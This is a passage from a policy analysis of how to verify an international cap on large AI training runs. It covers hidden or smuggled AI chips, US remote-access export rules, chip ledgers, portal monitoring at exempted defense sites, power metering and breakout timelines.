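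That analysis is about secret buildings. Chips could also be hidden at an exempted defense site, whose location is known but which inspectors cannot search freely. The owner of a secret data center has to disguise its power supply and cooling equipment, while a declared site has an innocent reason for both.

### Undeclared old stock

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million it attributes to China as a whole and 3.36 million owned by smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

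These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million are probably units of computing power, not chips. Epoch AI (2026) also corrected an error that had inflated the category of other owners by about a million. The stock has grown a lot since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

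Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced just 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large ones. A defense ministry may also have bought chips through contractors under classified budgets. Such purchases would be hard to find in the company accounts and analysts' estimates that Epoch AI relies on.

Chip failures would shrink a hidden stock only slowly. If one chip in twenty failed each year, 77% of the stock would still work after five years.

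### Purchase and requisition at home

A government with a large domestic AI industry could get uncapped chips more easily from that industry. Five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents, so 2,000 H100s would be one part in 7,000 of their total.

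Under an agreement, inspectors would also count the civilian chips, so a sudden transfer to the military would leave a gap in the records. A transfer would be easier to hide among discarded chips. A company with a million accelerators and the same failure rate would throw away 50,000 a year. It could declare 2,000 working chips broken and hand them to the ministry. Baker and colleagues therefore propose checking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and inspectors would have to watch the destruction.

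### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Indictments and press reports allege that nearly 300,000 were diverted or disappeared. Most of the rest comes from Epoch AI's assumption that investigators and journalists notice only about a quarter of diversion, a rate based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected.

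Two cases account for most of the allegations. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth arrived. It also says the front company could not store or use so many servers, which a visit to its premises might have revealed.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that Nvidia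 stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The case has also exposed divisions within the Trump administration, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

Smaller purchases are harder to notice. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

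Supplier inspections do not always help. A broker's $120 million order was large enough to require an on-site visit by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

The US government could obtain American chips legally, but China already has an undeclared stock of smuggled ones, because no seller can report their true location. A joint registry would have to begin with an amnesty or accept that hundreds of thousands of chips might be missing from it.

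### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A ministry could also rent uncapped chips abroad and use them over a network, without bringing them into its building. Until recently, US export controls did not prevent this. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that officials had held since 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export.

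On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring sellers to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers chips whose owner begins serving such customers after the original sale.

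The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. Data centers that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing chips among several buildings.

The department also restricted direct sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American companies. It sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

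An agreement with a defense exemption would need a similar rule for remote access, but with a lower threshold. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than six weeks. The American rule also depends on what the seller knows, and intelligence agencies are good at setting up front companies. Inspectors could monitor rented chips in member countries, so the main gap would be data centers in non-member countries.

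### Secret manufacture

Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these processors use.

A known factory could more easily underreport its output. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or 1% to 2% of American output. Even the lower figure is equivalent to more than 100,000 H100s. A factory of that size could hide the equivalent of 2,000 H100s among its defective chips, because that amount would be less than 2% of its production.

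Inspectors would therefore have to count rejects as well as finished accelerators. They could also check the factory's output against the memory delivered to it, since each accelerator needs several memory stacks.

### How small a hidden site can be

Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's approximation of one kilowatt per H100 and lists how long each site would need for a forbidden run at 40% utilization.

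| H100s | Power | What a satellite might see | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

A site too small for satellites to find reliably could thus finish the run within days. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single image-recognition test, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better, but they think nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that their owners are actively concealing.

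### Tracking chips from the factory

Because hidden chips are so hard to find, it is better to keep track of them from the start. The manufacturer would record each accelerator's identity before it left the factory, and inspectors would follow it to a declared site. A shared ledger would then have to balance:

chips made = chips at declared sites + chips in transit + chips destroyed

The ledger would need to list individual chips, because totals are too imprecise. A 1% error in a stock of 20 million is 200,000 chips, a hundred times the size of the hidden group in the opening example.

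Comparing two sets of trade records can expose a problem even when neither was designed to track AI chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about tracking new chips because so few companies make them, but they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This is a serious gap for a defense exemption, because the government that keeps the national ledger also controls the site under suspicion. Each side would need its own inspectors, or a neutral agency's, to count chips as they leave the other's factories.

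Location checks could keep the ledger up to date. A trusted server would give the chip the same signature test that inspectors use on sealed modules, and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within one millisecond proves the key is within 100 kilometers of the server.

Checking a chip's location by its replies is too coarse to distinguish a hall of capped chips from the room next door, and a classified site might not let its chips reply at all. The method works better for civilian chips. An accelerator that replies from Oregon cannot be on a base in Virginia, and if it stops replying, inspectors know which chip to look for.

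### Portal monitoring

The last chance to stop an uncapped chip is at the entrance to the exempted site. The best precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. A Soviet factory making the permitted SS-25 missile could have secretly made the similar but banned SS-20.

The treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams watched the perimeter and the gates, measured vehicles as they left, and could look inside any large enough to carry a relevant missile stage. They could do this without seeing the production lines. At Votkinsk, the Americans also X-rayed missiles inside their canisters and could have a few canisters opened each year. The arrangement lasted until 2001.

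At an exempted data center, monitors would mainly check what came in. It might work as follows:

1. Inspectors search the building before any secret equipment arrives, and the owner closes every entrance that is not needed.
2. All electronics enter through one screening room, where staff from both sides confirm that each accelerator belongs to an approved capped design.
3. The monitors add its identity to the ledger and turn away any other accelerator.
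4. They check outgoing equipment too, so that nobody can take capped chips elsewhere and modify them.

The normal flow of chips would be small. A site with 20,000 accelerators and an annual failure rate of one in twenty would need 1,000 replacements a year, equivalent to 125 servers of eight chips each.

The main difficulty is that accelerators are small. INF inspectors could ignore most vehicles because a missile stage is several meters long, but a person can carry an accelerator in a bag. At ten a day, staff could bring in 2,000 in less than seven months. Monitors would have to screen people as well as trucks, which a ministry would be unlikely to accept at the entrance to its headquarters. It might accept such screening at a separate building that contained only capped pods, the kind of site that Scher and Thiergart recommend.

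X-rays could also reveal secret equipment, so the two sides could agree on a scanner that compares each item with an approved design and displays only whether it matches. Because both would have to trust the scanner, it would need the same joint testing as any other device at the boundary.

### Whether a power meter would reveal 2,000 hidden chips

Suppose an exempted site declares 20,000 capped H100s and hides 2,000 uncapped ones. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because of the servers, network and cooling, so each H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts.

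| | Declared chips | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Power at full load, including cooling | 28 MW | 2.8 MW |
| Approximate cooling needed | 8,000 tons | 800 tons |

Cooling the hidden chips would take about three extra chillers of the size used at small data centers. Satellite images might show the chillers, but they would look like spare equipment for repairs and hot days.

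An ordinary electricity meter could easily measure an additional 2.8 megawatts, but inspectors would have trouble interpreting the reading because they would not know how hard the declared chips were working. If the ministry ran those chips at no more than 90% of full power, or 25.2 megawatts, the total including the hidden chips would never exceed the expected 28. An outside meter would therefore probably expose the hidden chips only if the owner was careless. A full-load test would not help either if the owner switched the hidden chips off first.

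Separate meters on the declared pods would work much better. Suppose that 1.2 of the 1.4 kilowatts per chip goes to servers and network equipment, and the other 0.2 to cooling and electrical losses. The declared pods would then use up to 24 megawatts and the rest of the building about four. If the owner connected the hidden chips to any circuit outside those pods, the rest of the building would use 6.8 megawatts, or 70% more. Inspectors would probably notice that even if the weather changed the cooling load by a megawatt.

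A sealed device could subtract the pods' power from the building's total and display only the difference. The rival would then learn much less about when analysts were busy, though it could still infer a little from the cooling.

The owner could try to bypass the meters by connecting the hidden chips to a declared pod's circuit, so inspectors would have to use seals to prevent this. The owner could also power the chips with a generator, but it would burn roughly 17,000 liters of diesel a day, and the monitors at the gate would see the deliveries.

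Fewer or newer chips would be harder to detect by their power draw. Two hundred hidden H100s would add only 0.28 megawatts and could perform 10^24 operations in about five months. About 230 Rubins could match 2,000 H100s at 8-bit arithmetic and would add little more than one megawatt, even at five kilowatts each, including cooling. Power measurements can therefore only supplement the ledger and the gate.

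### Breakout from a large capped pool

All of these routes involve diversion, which means secretly moving chips to a place or use that the agreement does not allow. The remedy is to make detection likely. A breakout happens in the open, so it is easy to detect, and the main concern is how long other governments have to respond.

A large capped pool can shorten that time considerably, because its owner already has the chips, power, cooling and staff. A ministry starting from nothing would have to obtain chips and build a data center. The figures in the table are calculated for a pool made up entirely of H100s, all working together at 40% utilization once the caps are gone.

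| Capped chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^26 if removing the caps takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 146 days | 206 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 89 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 63 days |

For a small forbidden run, almost all the warning has to come from the time needed to remove the caps. For a larger run, the agreement could also limit the size of the pool. If governments wanted 90 days' warning of a run of 10^26 operations, a pool of 20,000 chips would be acceptable even if the caps took no time to remove. With 100,000 chips, removing the caps would have to take at least 61 days.

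Because a stock of fast switches and cables would speed up removal, monitors at the gate should look for network equipment as well as uncapped chips.

How much danger the exempted pool adds depends on how many civilian chips a country could also use to break out. American technology companies own so many chips that an exempted pool of 100,000 would barely change how quickly the United States could break out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world's total, or about a million H100-equivalents, so a pool of the same size would be about a tenth as large as their legal stock. If an agreement shut down most civilian chips or moved them to places where inspectors could quickly disable them, the capped defense pool could become the fastest way to break out in either country.
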